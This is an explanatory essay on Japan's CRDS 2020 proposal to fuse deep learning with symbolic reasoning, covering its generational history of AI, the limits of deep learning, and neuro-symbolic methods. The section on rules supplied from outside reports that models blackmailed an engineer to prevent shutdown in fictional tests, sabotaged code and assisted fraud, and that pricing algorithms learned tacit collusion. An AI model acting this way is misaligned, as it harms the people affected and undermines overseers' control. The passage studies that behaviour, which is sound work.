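# The JST CRDS proposal for a fourth generation of AI: joining deep learning with knowledge and symbolic reasoning

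## What the proposal is and how it divides AI into generations

In March 2020, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), a Japanese public think tank, proposed that the state help build what it called fourth-generation AI (第4世代AI). Most AI at the time relied on deep learning, in which a program adjusts the connection strengths in a many-layered artificial neural network until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. CRDS proposed combining deep learning with symbolic reasoning, an older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as in formal logic. It called the combination "integrated AI" (融合AI).

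CRDS has been part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a research funder under the education and science ministry, since 2003. CRDS (2024) describes its task as providing neutral surveys, analysis and advice for national science policy. Among its reports are strategic proposals, each recommending a line of research on which the state should concentrate. CRDS publishes these proposals and sends them to policymakers and researchers, but they are not binding.

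CRDS's *第4世代AIの研究開発* (document number CRDS-FY2019-SP-08) recommends that Japan fund research that fuses deep learning with knowledge and symbolic reasoning, to produce AI that fits into society and grows alongside people. The English summary, *Research and Development on the Fourth Generation of AI* (2020), calls the two halves "fast response intelligence" and "deep deliberation intelligence". CRDS set four topics for this research: learning without labelled examples, safety in the real world, reasoning that takes account of context, and a search for principles common to both kinds of intelligence.

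### From a symposium to a proposal

CRDS states that the idea of writing the proposal came from attending a public symposium at the University of Tokyo on 22 January 2018, officially titled in English "Beyond Deep Learning: Toward Fusion with Symbol Reasoning". Hideyuki Nakashima, then a professor there, organised it with colleagues. The University of Tokyo's flyer, *深層学習の先にあるもの* (2018), states that deep learning alone could not produce a whole AI system. It adds that joining bottom-up machine learning with top-down inference was expected to produce a stronger system, but that nobody yet had a concrete way to do it. The talks ranged from symbolic reasoning inside a neural network's internal codes to language processing in the brain. A second symposium followed in March 2019.

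CRDS had published two other proposals on AI in 2018, one in March on supporting human decisions and one in December on engineering reliable AI software. Both dealt with problems that AI raises once it spreads through society, rather than with the technology itself. CRDS attributed each of the three booms in AI's history to a theoretical advance, so it made sense to ask where the next advance would come from.

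A team of ten worked on that question from June 2019 to February 2020. Yasunori Kimura, a principal fellow of CRDS, was in overall charge, and Toshikazu Fukushima (福島俊一) led the team. Fukushima's given name can also be read "Shunichi", but his JST e-mail address has "toshikazu". The other eight members came from CRDS's information science and life science units and from other JST departments. Because Fukushima presented the work in public, it is easy to mistake for one person's paper.

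Between July 2019 and January 2020 the team consulted 28 experts, whom the proposal lists by name. They included the neuroscientists Mitsuo Kawato and Kenji Doya, several roboticists, and people from industry such as Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. The list is strong but not independent, since it includes seven of the eight speakers CRDS names from the two Tokyo symposia. Their support for joining the two approaches is therefore weak evidence that the wider field agreed.

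The last step was a workshop on 30 January 2020, with five invited talks and observers from two ministries. It came too late to shape the basic scheme, because Fukushima (2020), in *人間中心社会に向けたAI研究開発の潮流*, had already shown all four generations on a slide at a press briefing eight days earlier. The record of the workshop discussion, CRDS's *深層学習と知識・記号推論の融合によるAI基盤技術の発展* (2020), contains sharper criticism of the scheme than the proposal does, from people who broadly supported it.

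### Four generations, three waves

The generations follow the booms in AI. In the late 1950s and 1960s, AI programs worked by search, trying possible steps to find a sequence that reached the goal. This succeeded on toy problems, which were small enough to keep the number of possibilities manageable. In the 1980s, people wrote dictionaries and rules by hand for programs to apply. From the 2000s on, machine learning, in which programs build their rules or models from large amounts of data, took over, and deep learning became central to it.

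Fukushima's press slides illustrate the change from rules to learning with a temperature alarm. A programmer can write the rule that a temperature above 90°C counts as abnormal, or can give a learning program many readings marked "normal" or "abnormal" and let it find the boundary. The first method is deductive because it applies a given rule, while the second is inductive because it derives the rule from examples. With the second method, nobody can be sure how the program will treat a case unlike any of its examples.

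In 2018, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had launched AI Next, a campaign worth more than two billion dollars, and divided the history of AI differently, into three "waves". The two schemes correspond as follows.

| CRDS's generation | Period | Method | DARPA's wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late 1950s and 1960s | Search on toy problems | (not counted) |
| Second | 1980s | Rules and dictionaries written by hand | First: handcrafted knowledge |
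| Third | 2000s on | Machine learning from large data, above all deep learning | Second: statistical learning |
| Fourth | Proposed in 2020 | Deep learning joined with knowledge and symbolic reasoning | Third: contextual reasoning |

The numbers differ only because DARPA starts with expert systems, the rule-based programs that held specialists' knowledge, and leaves out the search programs before them. Fukushima could have borrowed DARPA's term. At the workshop he explained that the phase was the same but the content slightly different, and so he avoided it. He also called "fourth generation" a placeholder and admitted that the expression was not widely accepted. (It has no connection with Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project of the 1980s, which counted generations of computers.)

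The difference in content is larger than Fukushima made it sound. DARPA defined its third wave by an ability, understanding context, and left open how to achieve it. Its Machine Common Sense programme, which CRDS describes, had two parts. In one, researchers were to model how infants come to grasp objects, places and other agents, and to compare the models with the milestones that children reach between birth and 18 months. In the other, they were to build a store of everyday knowledge by having a program read the web. Neither part requires symbolic logic. CRDS noted that Cyc, a project that had been encoding common sense by hand since 1985, ran into trouble because strictly defined symbols could not cope with the shades of human concepts or the ambiguity of ordinary language. Fukushima said at the workshop that DARPA's third wave would turn out to be a fusion of the two traditions, but he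 presented this as a guess.

Work on rules and work on neural networks ran side by side from the start, which a count by booms also obscures by suggesting that neural networks replaced rules. Fukushima (2020), in *次世代AI研究開発(2)さらなる進化に向けて*, drew the two as parallel lines in a diagram for a conference session three months after the proposal came out. The symbolic side of the timeline shows theorem proving, expert systems, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and large knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked concepts. The other side shows the perceptron (an early neural network), backpropagation (the standard method for training such networks), statistical pattern recognition and deep learning. According to a note on the diagram, some of this work did not count as AI at the time.

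Hideki Asoh of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, whose diagram Fukushima had adapted, also said at the workshop that AI and statistical machine learning began as separate disciplines. Asoh had written about "soft symbols" in a book on neural networks in 1988, in the middle of what CRDS calls the second generation, so the wish to combine the two is older than the third generation. According to Fukushima, by 2020 deep learning had come close enough to handling symbols for the combination to look feasible.

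The fourth generation also differs from the earlier ones because it is a goal. Search, handwritten rules and machine learning are methods that people had already used to build working systems before anyone gave them generation numbers. In 2020, CRDS described the field as still exploring how to combine deep learning with knowledge and symbolic reasoning, and expected the best mechanism to emerge from many different attempts. A fourth-generation system is therefore harder to identify than an expert system, which is recognisable from how it works, because people must first agree on what counts as combining the two kinds of AI.

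### Fast and slow thinking

CRDS's account of what needs joining starts from psychology. Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, popularised the idea that people think in two modes, System 1 and System 2. Recognising a friend's face is a task for System 1, and long division is one for System 2. The proposal has this table of contrasts:

| System 1 (fast-response) | System 2 (deliberative) |
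|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Intuitive | Logical |
| Unconscious | Conscious |
| Non-verbal | Verbal |
| Habitual | Planning and reasoning |

CRDS placed the deep learning of 2020 in the left column and symbolic reasoning in the right. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had also used Kahneman's terms, System 1 and System 2, in the title of a December 2019 lecture.

CRDS added to the psychology brain research by Masamichi Sakagami and colleagues, who distinguish two decision-making systems. The model-free system, in the basal ganglia, links an event directly to the reward that tends to follow it. The model-based system, in the prefrontal cortex, links the two through an internal process.

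Standard formulas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with rewards, make the contrast precise. A model-free learner keeps one number Q(a) for each action a. After taking the action and receiving a reward r, it updates that number to Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)), where α is a small learning rate. A model-based learner estimates the probability P(s|a) that action a leads to outcome s. When it needs the action's value, it sums P(s|a)·V(s) over all outcomes, where V(s) is the current value of outcome s. Suppose someone walks to the same café every morning and hears that it has closed. A model-based learner would set the value of arriving there to zero and go elsewhere at once, whereas a model-free learner would have to make several unrewarded trips before Q fell far enough for it to switch.

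This distinction is real and suggests that a second kind of processing is worth having, but it supports the rest of CRDS's scheme less well. Deep learning fits functions to data, and the function can just as well be P(s|a), the model that a planner needs. At the workshop, Asoh described research of this kind, in which neural networks learn a "world model" from observation. The likeness between deep learning and the model-free system comes from how people mostly used neural networks around 2020 rather than from how the networks work.

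### Three contrasts in one

CRDS's distinction between fast-response and deliberative intelligence combines three contrasts. The first, between fast and slow, concerns how long a system works on a problem and whether it plans. The second, between perception and movement and language and logic, concerns subject matter. The third, between inductive and deductive, concerns where the rules come from. CRDS qualified how closely these contrasts align, writing that language and logic are "roughly" deliberative, that induction is only the starting point on the fast side, and that researchers who work with neural networks expect to reach deliberation too.

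The fit was already imperfect in 2020, as some of CRDS's own examples show. In 2018, computers beat the human score on a reading comprehension test that required finding answers to questions in a given text. But according to an analysis CRDS cited, these systems relied on statistical patterns and kept producing answers even when the text made no sense, which means they handled language without deliberation. A clearer example is a language model that writes a fluent paragraph by predicting one word after another, with no plan for where the paragraph is going.

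AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, is the opposite case. Its neural networks evaluate a position quickly, while a slower search procedure plans ahead by working through possible continuations move by move, without using language. Asoh argued that since evaluating the board is System 1 and looking ahead is System 2, AlphaGo had perhaps already joined them. CRDS classed AlphaGo as a "loose combination", a conventional program in which machine learning makes the search more efficient, and held that a closer fusion was necessary. Asoh answered, in effect, that the need for closer fusion depends on the task. A Go position can be written down so compactly that closer fusion would gain nothing.

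The pairing of induction with fast thinking has held up worst. Since 2024, AI companies have released language models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models are slow, work in words, and plan and correct themselves, so they fit the right-hand column of CRDS's table on nearly every line. Yet they are entirely inductive systems, because they acquired all of these traits through training.

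What counts as a fourth-generation system today therefore depends on which contrast one treats as fundamental. If it is slow thinking, there is a good case that the reasoning models of 2026 qualify. If it is rules supplied from outside, they don't qualify unless someone connects them to a separate tool such as a proof checker. If it is the link between language and the physical world, the systems to test are robots.

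At the workshop, one participant objected to the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up", and Asoh agreed that they were wrong. He added that "data and knowledge" was no better, because what a machine learns from data is also knowledge. According to CRDS's record of the exchange, Kentaro Inui, a language-processing specialist at Tohoku University, pointed out that the plan mixed two oppositions, symbols against neural networks and language against the world of the senses, and that joining one pair is a quite different problem from joining the other. Fukushima replied that fusion had several sides and that he was unsure which one to call essential. The proposal published in March still included all of them in its definition.

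## The case for a fourth generation: data, generalization, explanation and trust

CRDS drew its case for fourth-generation AI from the technical limits of deep learning, the demands of society and the example of human intelligence. Its argument has four steps:

1. Deep learning needs too much data and computing, copes badly with situations unlike its training, and neither understands meaning nor explains its results.
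2. Society wants AI to obey rules, and a program cannot pick up many of those rules from data.
3. People learn from little, handle new situations and follow rules, because they deliberate as well as react.
4. AI therefore needs deliberation too, in the form of symbolic, deductive reasoning.

The evidence for the first step of the argument was good in 2020, although some of it is now badly out of date. The last step was already weak then.

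### Data and computing

In 2020, most applications of deep learning used supervised learning, which requires examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs tagged "cat" or "dog". CRDS's press slides from January of that year mention 300 million images for learning to detect objects and a billion words for learning to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. The second figure comes from a 2001 paper, so it illustrates the data requirements of machine learning in general rather than of deep learning.

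CRDS reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017, took 300,000 times as much computing to train as AlexNet, the network that won an image recognition contest in 2012. That is about 18 doublings in five years, or one every three to four months. CRDS also quoted estimates, based on cloud prices, that a single training run cost 6,900 dollars for BERT (2018) and 61,000 dollars for XLNet (2019), both language models. These figures are rough, as the press slides give XLNet's cost as 61,000 or 250,000 dollars.

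CRDS counted data and computing as one limit, but its own examples show that the two are separate. AlphaGo Zero used no human games because it learned by playing against itself. BERT learned mostly from unlabelled text by self-supervised learning. The training procedure hides some words in a sentence and adjusts the network until it predicts them well, so the hidden words serve as the labels. CRDS itself wrote that self-supervised learning removed the need to prepare labels but used even more computing, and that it worked only in narrow cases such as simple motion control and language modelling.

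Language modelling turned out to have broad uses. Companies scaled it up until a single model could translate, write programs and answer questions without a separate labelled data set for each task. People still supply examples and ratings in the later stages of training, but the shortage of labels no longer holds the field back as it did. Computing, however, now costs far more than five-figure sums, and CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流2025*, a survey of AI research, still lists resource efficiency as a weakness of current models. More deep learning has therefore removed half of this limit, without any help from symbolic reasoning.

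### Unfamiliar situations

A program that learns from examples is fairly reliable when it interpolates, meaning that a new case lies among the examples it has seen, but much less reliable when it extrapolates beyond them. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is the square of its speed in km/h, divided by 200, and a program fits a straight line through measurements at 20 and 60 km/h. At 50 km/h the line gives 14 metres, close to the true 12.5. At 120 km/h it gives 42 metres, but the car needs 72.

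Deep networks fit far more flexible curves, but they too can fail on inputs unlike their training data. According to the CRDS slides, Volvo exported a system for detecting large animals that recognised deer but missed kangaroos. Deep networks may also fail without warning. CRDS reproduced an experiment in which a network assigned labels with high confidence to images that were far outside its training data and meaningless to a human eye.

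This can happen because the last step of such a network usually converts a score z for each category into a share, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which people read as confidence. The shares always add up to one, so "none of these" is not a possible answer unless somebody has added it as a category. With two categories, if one scores five points higher than the other, its share is more than 99%, even if the picture shows neither.

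Attackers can deliberately look for errors. Because the network is a mathematical function, they can calculate which small changes to an image raise the score of a wrong category fastest, and make only those. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. In CRDS's example, small black and white marks on a stop sign caused a network that had previously recognised it to misclassify it as a speed limit sign. Unlike the kangaroos, the altered sign is hardly an unfamiliar case, because anyone can still see that it is a stop sign. The error shows that the network was relying on details that people ignore.

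It is hard to measure how far the problem persists, because nobody outside the companies knows what a model was trained on. One indirect test is whether a model that solves a problem can solve it again, including in a slightly different form. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every run.

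Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get all four of a set of independent questions right only 89% of the time. The test is also harder than everyday use, because every group started from a question that at least one of five slightly older models had failed. Still, 86% on easy questions is far too low for a system that acts without supervision. Of the wrong answers, 73% were on visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than on text. CRDS was right that this limit would be hard to overcome, but the models are now weakest at perception, which CRDS considered a strength of deep learning.

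### Meaning and explanation

One of the two complaints CRDS put under its third limit was that deep learning did not understand what it processed. CRDS said that reading systems kept answering questions when the text made no sense, and that they still scored far below people on questions chosen to require an understanding of the passage.

This complaint would be hard to defend now. A model can misread a passage, but the same kind of model also does work that nobody could do by matching surface patterns. Kelly and colleagues contrast the mistakes in their test with the computer-checked progress that AI helped make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on how the word is defined, but CRDS's prediction about the limits of what deep learning could do with language and logic was wrong.

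The other complaint was that nobody could say why a network gave a particular answer. A network stores what it has learned as a huge number of connection strengths, which people cannot read as reasons. CRDS gave the example of a car or robot whose movement causes an accident. The fault could lie in a programming error, skewed training data, the software around the network or the driver's settings, and if investigators cannot tell which, they cannot settle who is responsible. A similar problem arises when a system classes someone as suspicious without giving a reason.

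The reasoning steps that models now generate may not supply the explanation that deep learning lacks. The same network produces the steps and the answer, and the steps can be sensible without describing what caused the answer. Similarly, a driver who says "I braked because I saw the child" may have braked first and noticed the child afterwards.

The record of what a model saw and did is more useful to investigators than its reasons. *TuringSpace* (2026), which presents a set of interactive puzzles that test a sense of space, assigns one root cause to each of 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The cause was perception if the first decisive mistake was misreading a screenshot the model had already received, reasoning if the model read the scene correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, and interaction in all other cases. This would have helped an accident investigator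 in 2020 because it locates the fault in the sequence of events, but it doesn't explain why the network misread the picture. Interpretability researchers, who try to trace answers to parts of a network, have made some progress on that question, but CRDS's 2025 survey still described the mechanism behind the models' performance as unclear.

### Rules supplied from outside

The Japanese government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. They rest on three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and cover seven subjects: human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness together with accountability and transparency. CRDS observed that many such principles concern the attitude of the people who build or use AI, while others depend on the technology. Fairness, accountability, transparency and security are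 hard to achieve if the algorithm does not allow for them, and human-centredness requires a system that people can control.

From this CRDS concluded that AI needs a mechanism for handling rules and constraints that people supply from outside, in addition to what it infers from data. The CRDS slides list statutes and national rules, common sense and customs, and the principles themselves as things a machine is not meant to learn from data. Language models have since learned a good deal about all of these from text. But learning about a rule does not ensure that a system will follow it, and CRDS gave an example of one that did not.

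According to CRDS, automated negotiation programs learned to collude once machine learning optimised them, which showed that someone must impose a ban on collusion from outside. Its footnote cites a presentation on Q-learning by the economist Sergio Pastorello, which appears to concern work he co-authored, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*. The programs in that paper set prices without negotiating or communicating with each other.

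The experiment simulates a market in which each seller is a Q-learning program, a model-free learner that keeps a separate value Q(s,a) for each price a in each situation s. The situation consists of the prices that all sellers charged in the last few rounds. After each round it changes that value to

(1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·(π + δ·max Q(s′,a′)),

where α is again the learning rate, π the profit it has just made, s′ the new situation, and δ, a number below one, the weight of the future. The maximum is over the prices a′ that it could charge next. Nothing in the formula mentions other sellers' interests or tells the program to cooperate.

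Collusion becomes possible when the situation includes past prices, because a program can then respond to a rival's price cut. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each per round at a high price and 6 each at a low one, and a seller who undercuts the other earns 15 for one round. If undercutting sets off three rounds of low prices, the seller who undercut earns 15 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 33 over four rounds, compared with 40 for keeping the price high. The high price is therefore more profitable as long as future earnings are given enough weight. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs learned this kind of strategy by trial and error. The programs kept prices above the competitive level, punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but it remained substantial with three or four, whereas human subjects who cannot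 talk to each other rarely manage it with three.

The danger in real markets is less certain. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined how this type of program learns, and its later journal version concludes that the program reaches collusion only over periods too long to matter to a firm. The sellers must also use the same program with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though a different pricing rule would earn them more. This suggests that they would need a cartel agreement first.

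The example still serves CRDS's purpose, because it shows that a program rewarded only for profit will pursue it in ways that society may not want. It is less clear what rule CRDS would have supplied. Calvano and colleagues pointed out that collusion without communication or agreement was not illegal in most countries, including the United States and those of Europe. A simple check on each price could not detect the collusion either, because a high price may mean only that the program has not yet learned to compete. The collusion lies in how prices respond to one another over many rounds. A rule against reacting to rivals' past prices would also prevent much ordinary competition.

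AI companies have since taken a different approach, describing in plain language how a model should behave and training it accordingly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Some firm boundaries remain, but on the whole this is a move away from the explicit rules that CRDS had in mind.

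*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such training carries over. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers trained older Claude models on a quite different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one of these tests fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

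People can therefore supply rules from outside without a symbolic mechanism, which CRDS did not foresee. But a trained rule is a tendency that may fail in situations unlike the training, so the second limit still applies. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A rule in ordinary program code, by contrast, applies whenever its condition holds. CRDS's case for an explicit mechanism is as strong as it was in 2020 for rules that people can state precisely, such as a spending limit or a list of forbidden commands.

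### The comparison with people

CRDS regarded humans as proof that the limits can be overcome. A small child learns words without millions of labelled pictures, and people apply what they have learned to new cases. They also deliberate, and CRDS inferred that adding deliberation to AI would help remove the limits.

Children are an awkward example here because they learn words at an age when they are poor at deliberate, logical reasoning. Something else probably makes them efficient learners. The brain research summarised in CRDS's appendix also suggests an explanation other than logical reasoning. CRDS consulted the neuroscientist Kenji Doya and the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, who said the brain can learn from little data because it can simulate the world internally, rework past experience and learn how to learn. These abilities don't require formal logic. Doya and Matsuo also noted that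 the brain runs on 20 watts, whereas AlphaGo drew 250 kilowatts.

People have these limits too. In the same CRDS slides, Fukushima described how people overlook critical factors in complex decisions and accept fake news that suits their opinions, and he proposed AI as a remedy. People also form cartels knowing that the law forbids them. Human deliberation gives good reason to think that planning and checking are useful, but they do not ensure that rules are obeyed.

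### From a missing ability to symbolic logic

Even if deep learning in 2020 lacked deliberation, symbolic reasoning was not necessarily needed to supply it. CRDS cited Yoshua Bengio's 2019 lecture on System 2 as pointing in exactly the direction it was proposing, but Bengio took a different view on this point. According to CRDS's summary, he said that the way forward was not a return to classical symbolic AI, and he expected an important role for attention, a technique by which a network weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others. Today's reasoning models have shown Bengio to be right, at least about planning and logic in words.

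The argument from trust has a further gap, because a rule works only on what the system perceives. A car with the rule "stop at every stop sign" would drive past the altered sign in CRDS's example, even though the rule is correct and the logic is sound, because the network would classify the sign as a speed limit.

Recent tests suggest that this gap matters more than faulty logic, at least in visual tasks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures on questions of visual intuition and attributes 53% to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture does not show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. A test of visual intuition will find many visual errors, so the exact shares mean little. But in *TuringSpace*, too, the largest single cause of failure was a visual error. Misjudging depth, such as taking the nearest glass for the fullest, accounted for 152 of the 380 failures. *Lost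 in Perception* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect, although it covers weaker models. When researchers replaced a misread physics or geometry diagram with a correct description, the models solved many, but not all, of the problems they had failed.

Asking the same system to repeat a task is a weak safeguard against error. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models that had clicked on the wrong point of an image made the same mistake on a second try in 64% to 83% of cases. A different model chose the same wrong point in only 29% to 48% of cases. A second check is therefore useful when it comes from a system that makes different errors, which can be another neural network.

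CRDS could reasonably reply that a human driver who saw the altered sign would also notice that it was red, eight-sided and at a junction, and would doubt that it was a speed limit. The driver's knowledge corrects perception before any rule is applied. Rules that act only on a network's finished output cannot do this, so the argument supports CRDS's demand for a closer combination much better than it supports simply adding rules.

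## How deep learning and symbolic reasoning were to be joined

CRDS set researchers four tasks:

1. Build AI that gains knowledge and grows without labelled data.
2. Make AI safe and robust in the real world.
3. Make AI reason and act in a way that suits the context.
4. Find principles that cover both fast-response and deliberative intelligence, and build AI on them.

Each of the first three tasks addresses one limit of deep learning, and a team succeeds when its system gains the missing function. CRDS feared that teams would find a separate fix for each problem and that the fixes would not fit together. To prevent this, it added the fourth task, which draws on brain science and on robotics modelled on child development. Work on the first three tasks and work on the fourth would also inform each other. For instance, if three separate fixes each brought some improvement, whatever they had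 in common would be a clue to the underlying principle.

This worry was reasonable, but self-supervised learning unexpectedly provided a general method without anyone first working out the principles. CRDS had listed it under the first task as a way to reduce the need for labelled data, and it proved useful far beyond that task.

### Loose combinations

CRDS sorted existing attempts into six types, ordered roughly from loose to tight integration. They differ mainly in what passes between the learned and symbolic parts, and in whether one part can correct the other.

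In the loosest type of integration, little more than a score or a proposed action passes between the learned and symbolic parts, as in AlphaGo. IBM's Watson and the statistical translation systems of the 2000s also used learned scores inside a conventional program.

The other loose form is the safety envelope. Engineers work out a safe range by deduction, and an ordinary program keeps the learned part inside it. For example, a warehouse robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v, so with an obstacle d metres ahead its speed must not exceed 2√d. If the obstacle is one metre away and the network outputs a speed of 3 metres per second, the program allows only 2. This limit holds however badly the network performs, but it depends on d, so the distance should come from a sensor that doesn't rely on the same network. A program can also reject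 any network output that breaks a rule. CRDS cautioned that engineers had to build much of this anew for each application.

The second type puts knowledge into a network. SenseBERT, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, combines the language model BERT with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The network learns to predict both a hidden word and its broad category, so it should classify "bass" as an animal in a sentence about fishing and as an object in one about a band. Fujitsu Laboratories instead kept the knowledge outside its network, Deep Tensor. When the network links a genetic mutation to a disease, it also outputs the factors that most influenced the result, and a program looks these up in a knowledge graph built from research papers and databases. A doctor can check the path through the graph, which shows that the link is plausible given published research but doesn't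 quite show why the network made it.

The third type combines simulation with learning. Weather forecasters run equations forward and then correct the result with measurements, which is called data assimilation. In its simplest form, the correction is a weighted average. If the simulation gives 20°C with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer reads 23°C with a variance of 1, the measurement gets a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the corrected value is 22.4°C. CRDS gave this type its own conference session in 2022, arguing that simulation can cover rare or extreme events for which there is little data, while learning makes simulations faster and easier to adjust. The equations are deductive in CRDS's sense, but no program draws logical conclusions from symbols, so this type supports the case for building in knowledge more than the case for symbolic reasoning.

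### From a picture to a plan

The fourth type translates what a network perceives into logic. CRDS's main example was a puzzle solver from IBM, which Asai (2019), in *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images*, describes as an extension of Latplan, an earlier system by Asai and Fukunaga. One test was the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. The system gets from pictures of the puzzle to a solution in five steps:

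1. A separate program cuts the picture into tiles and describes each one by its pixels and position.
2. A network picks out groups of tiles and decides, for each of several relations, whether it is true or false of them. Nobody tells the network what the relations are. It has to find ones from which a second network can reconstruct the tiles.
3. From pairs of pictures taken before and after a move, the system derives rules stating when a move is possible and which facts it changes.
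4. An ordinary planning program receives the rules, the starting position and the goal, and searches for a sequence of moves.
5. The second network turns each position in the plan back into a picture, so that a person can follow it.

The second step is difficult because a planner needs true or false, whereas a network learns by small adjustments. Asai's solution is a function with a "temperature" τ that falls during training. Apart from some random noise, the function turns odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "true" into 4^(1/τ) to 1. The odds are still 4 to 1 at τ = 1, but about a million to one at τ = 0.1. The network can therefore start training with values between true and false and end with values very close to one or the other.

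Information flows only one way through this system, from the network to the planner. If the network gets a relation wrong, the planner will solve the wrong puzzle, and its plan will not correct the network. The relations also have no names. A person who sees that a relation holds between a monkey and a banana may guess that it means "eats" or "holds", but the system cannot apply a rule about eating until somebody makes that guess. This is awkward for CRDS, which wanted symbols partly so that people could give AI rules from outside.

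Later work eased the problem by supplying some of the vocabulary. In *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded*, Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner (2022) noted that methods without deep learning found rules much like those a person would write, while deep learning could connect its relations to images. They combined these strengths, but started from pictures already translated into shapes and relations such as "left" and "above".

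### Training both parts together

In the fifth type, the learned and symbolic parts are trained together, so an error in the answer can be used to correct both. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. One network turns each object into a list of numbers. Another translates the question into a short program, which a symbolic executor runs on the objects.

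For "How many red objects are there?", the program filters for red and counts. The filter gives each object a probability of being red, based on how closely the numbers representing the object match a learned pattern for "red". With four objects, the probabilities might be 0.98, 0.03, 0.96 and 0.02, which add up to about two. If the right answer is three, training uses calculus to adjust the image network so that the total rises. The language network cannot learn this way, because a program either contains a step or doesn't. Instead, it tries out programs and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training begins with simple questions about scenes of at most three objects, and Mao and colleagues found this gradual order essential.

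The system learned from 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the 70,000 in the standard training set. It recognised colours, shapes, materials and sizes with about 99% accuracy, but did less well on spatial relations. On simple counting questions it scored 98.7%, against 90.6% for an older system that needed 700,000 example programs. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) adds that, after training on small scenes and simple questions, the system could directly handle more complex ones, and every system compared with it did much worse.

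These results are good evidence that the combination saves data, but parts of the system were built or trained beforehand. Mao and colleagues wrote the programming language by hand, including operations such as filtering, and their object detector had been trained on another 4,000 images with the objects marked. The scenes were also far tidier than a real room.

### Symbols from experience

CRDS's sixth type, symbol emergence robotics, is more a field of research than a method. It starts from a criticism of the symbol grounding problem, which the philosopher Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad asked how the symbols in a program can get their meaning from things in the world, and the criticism is that this question assumes the symbols come first. People divide up the world differently. Japanese speakers, for example, use *ao*, usually translated as "blue", for some things that English speakers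 call green. Researchers in this field therefore want robots to form categories from their own experience and learn from people what to call them.

According to CRDS, Takayuki Nagai of Osaka University described one such experiment at the January 2020 workshop. For about a month, people gave a robot 499 objects from 81 categories to look at, grasp and shake. They also talked to it about the objects. The robot began with a model of speech sounds but no words. After more than 100 hours, it could classify about 60% of the objects correctly. Nagai conceded that the method did not scale up, partly because of the statistical models it used.

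### Do symbols have to be built in?

Researchers who wanted to join the two kinds of intelligence disagreed about whether symbolic reasoning had to be designed in. Three of them explained their positions at a session of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence on 9 June 2020.

Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo compared intelligence to a two-storey building, a model that CRDS had placed in its fifth type. The lower storey, which he called the "animal OS", learns a world model by predicting what it will perceive next. The upper storey, a "language app", learns by predicting what other people will say, and draws on the same world model. Matsuo wanted to train such systems to minimise a sum of four terms:

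L = perception error + utterance error + performance loss of other agents + distance from real data.

The third term rewards a system for saying things that help others. The fourth keeps a group of systems from inventing a language unlike any that people speak.

Matsuo suspected that language began between mothers and infants. Human babies cannot cling to fur, so a mother who put hers down had to judge its state from its cries. With words, a person could pass on in one sentence what had taken long experience to learn. Matsuo compared this to distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a large one. On this view, logic and mathematics developed late, as people exchanged and refined words. When a listener asked whether reasoning with rules such as "A implies B" and "B implies C" needed a separate mechanism, Matsuo said it should not. All this was a hypothesis and a research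 plan, not yet implemented in a working system.

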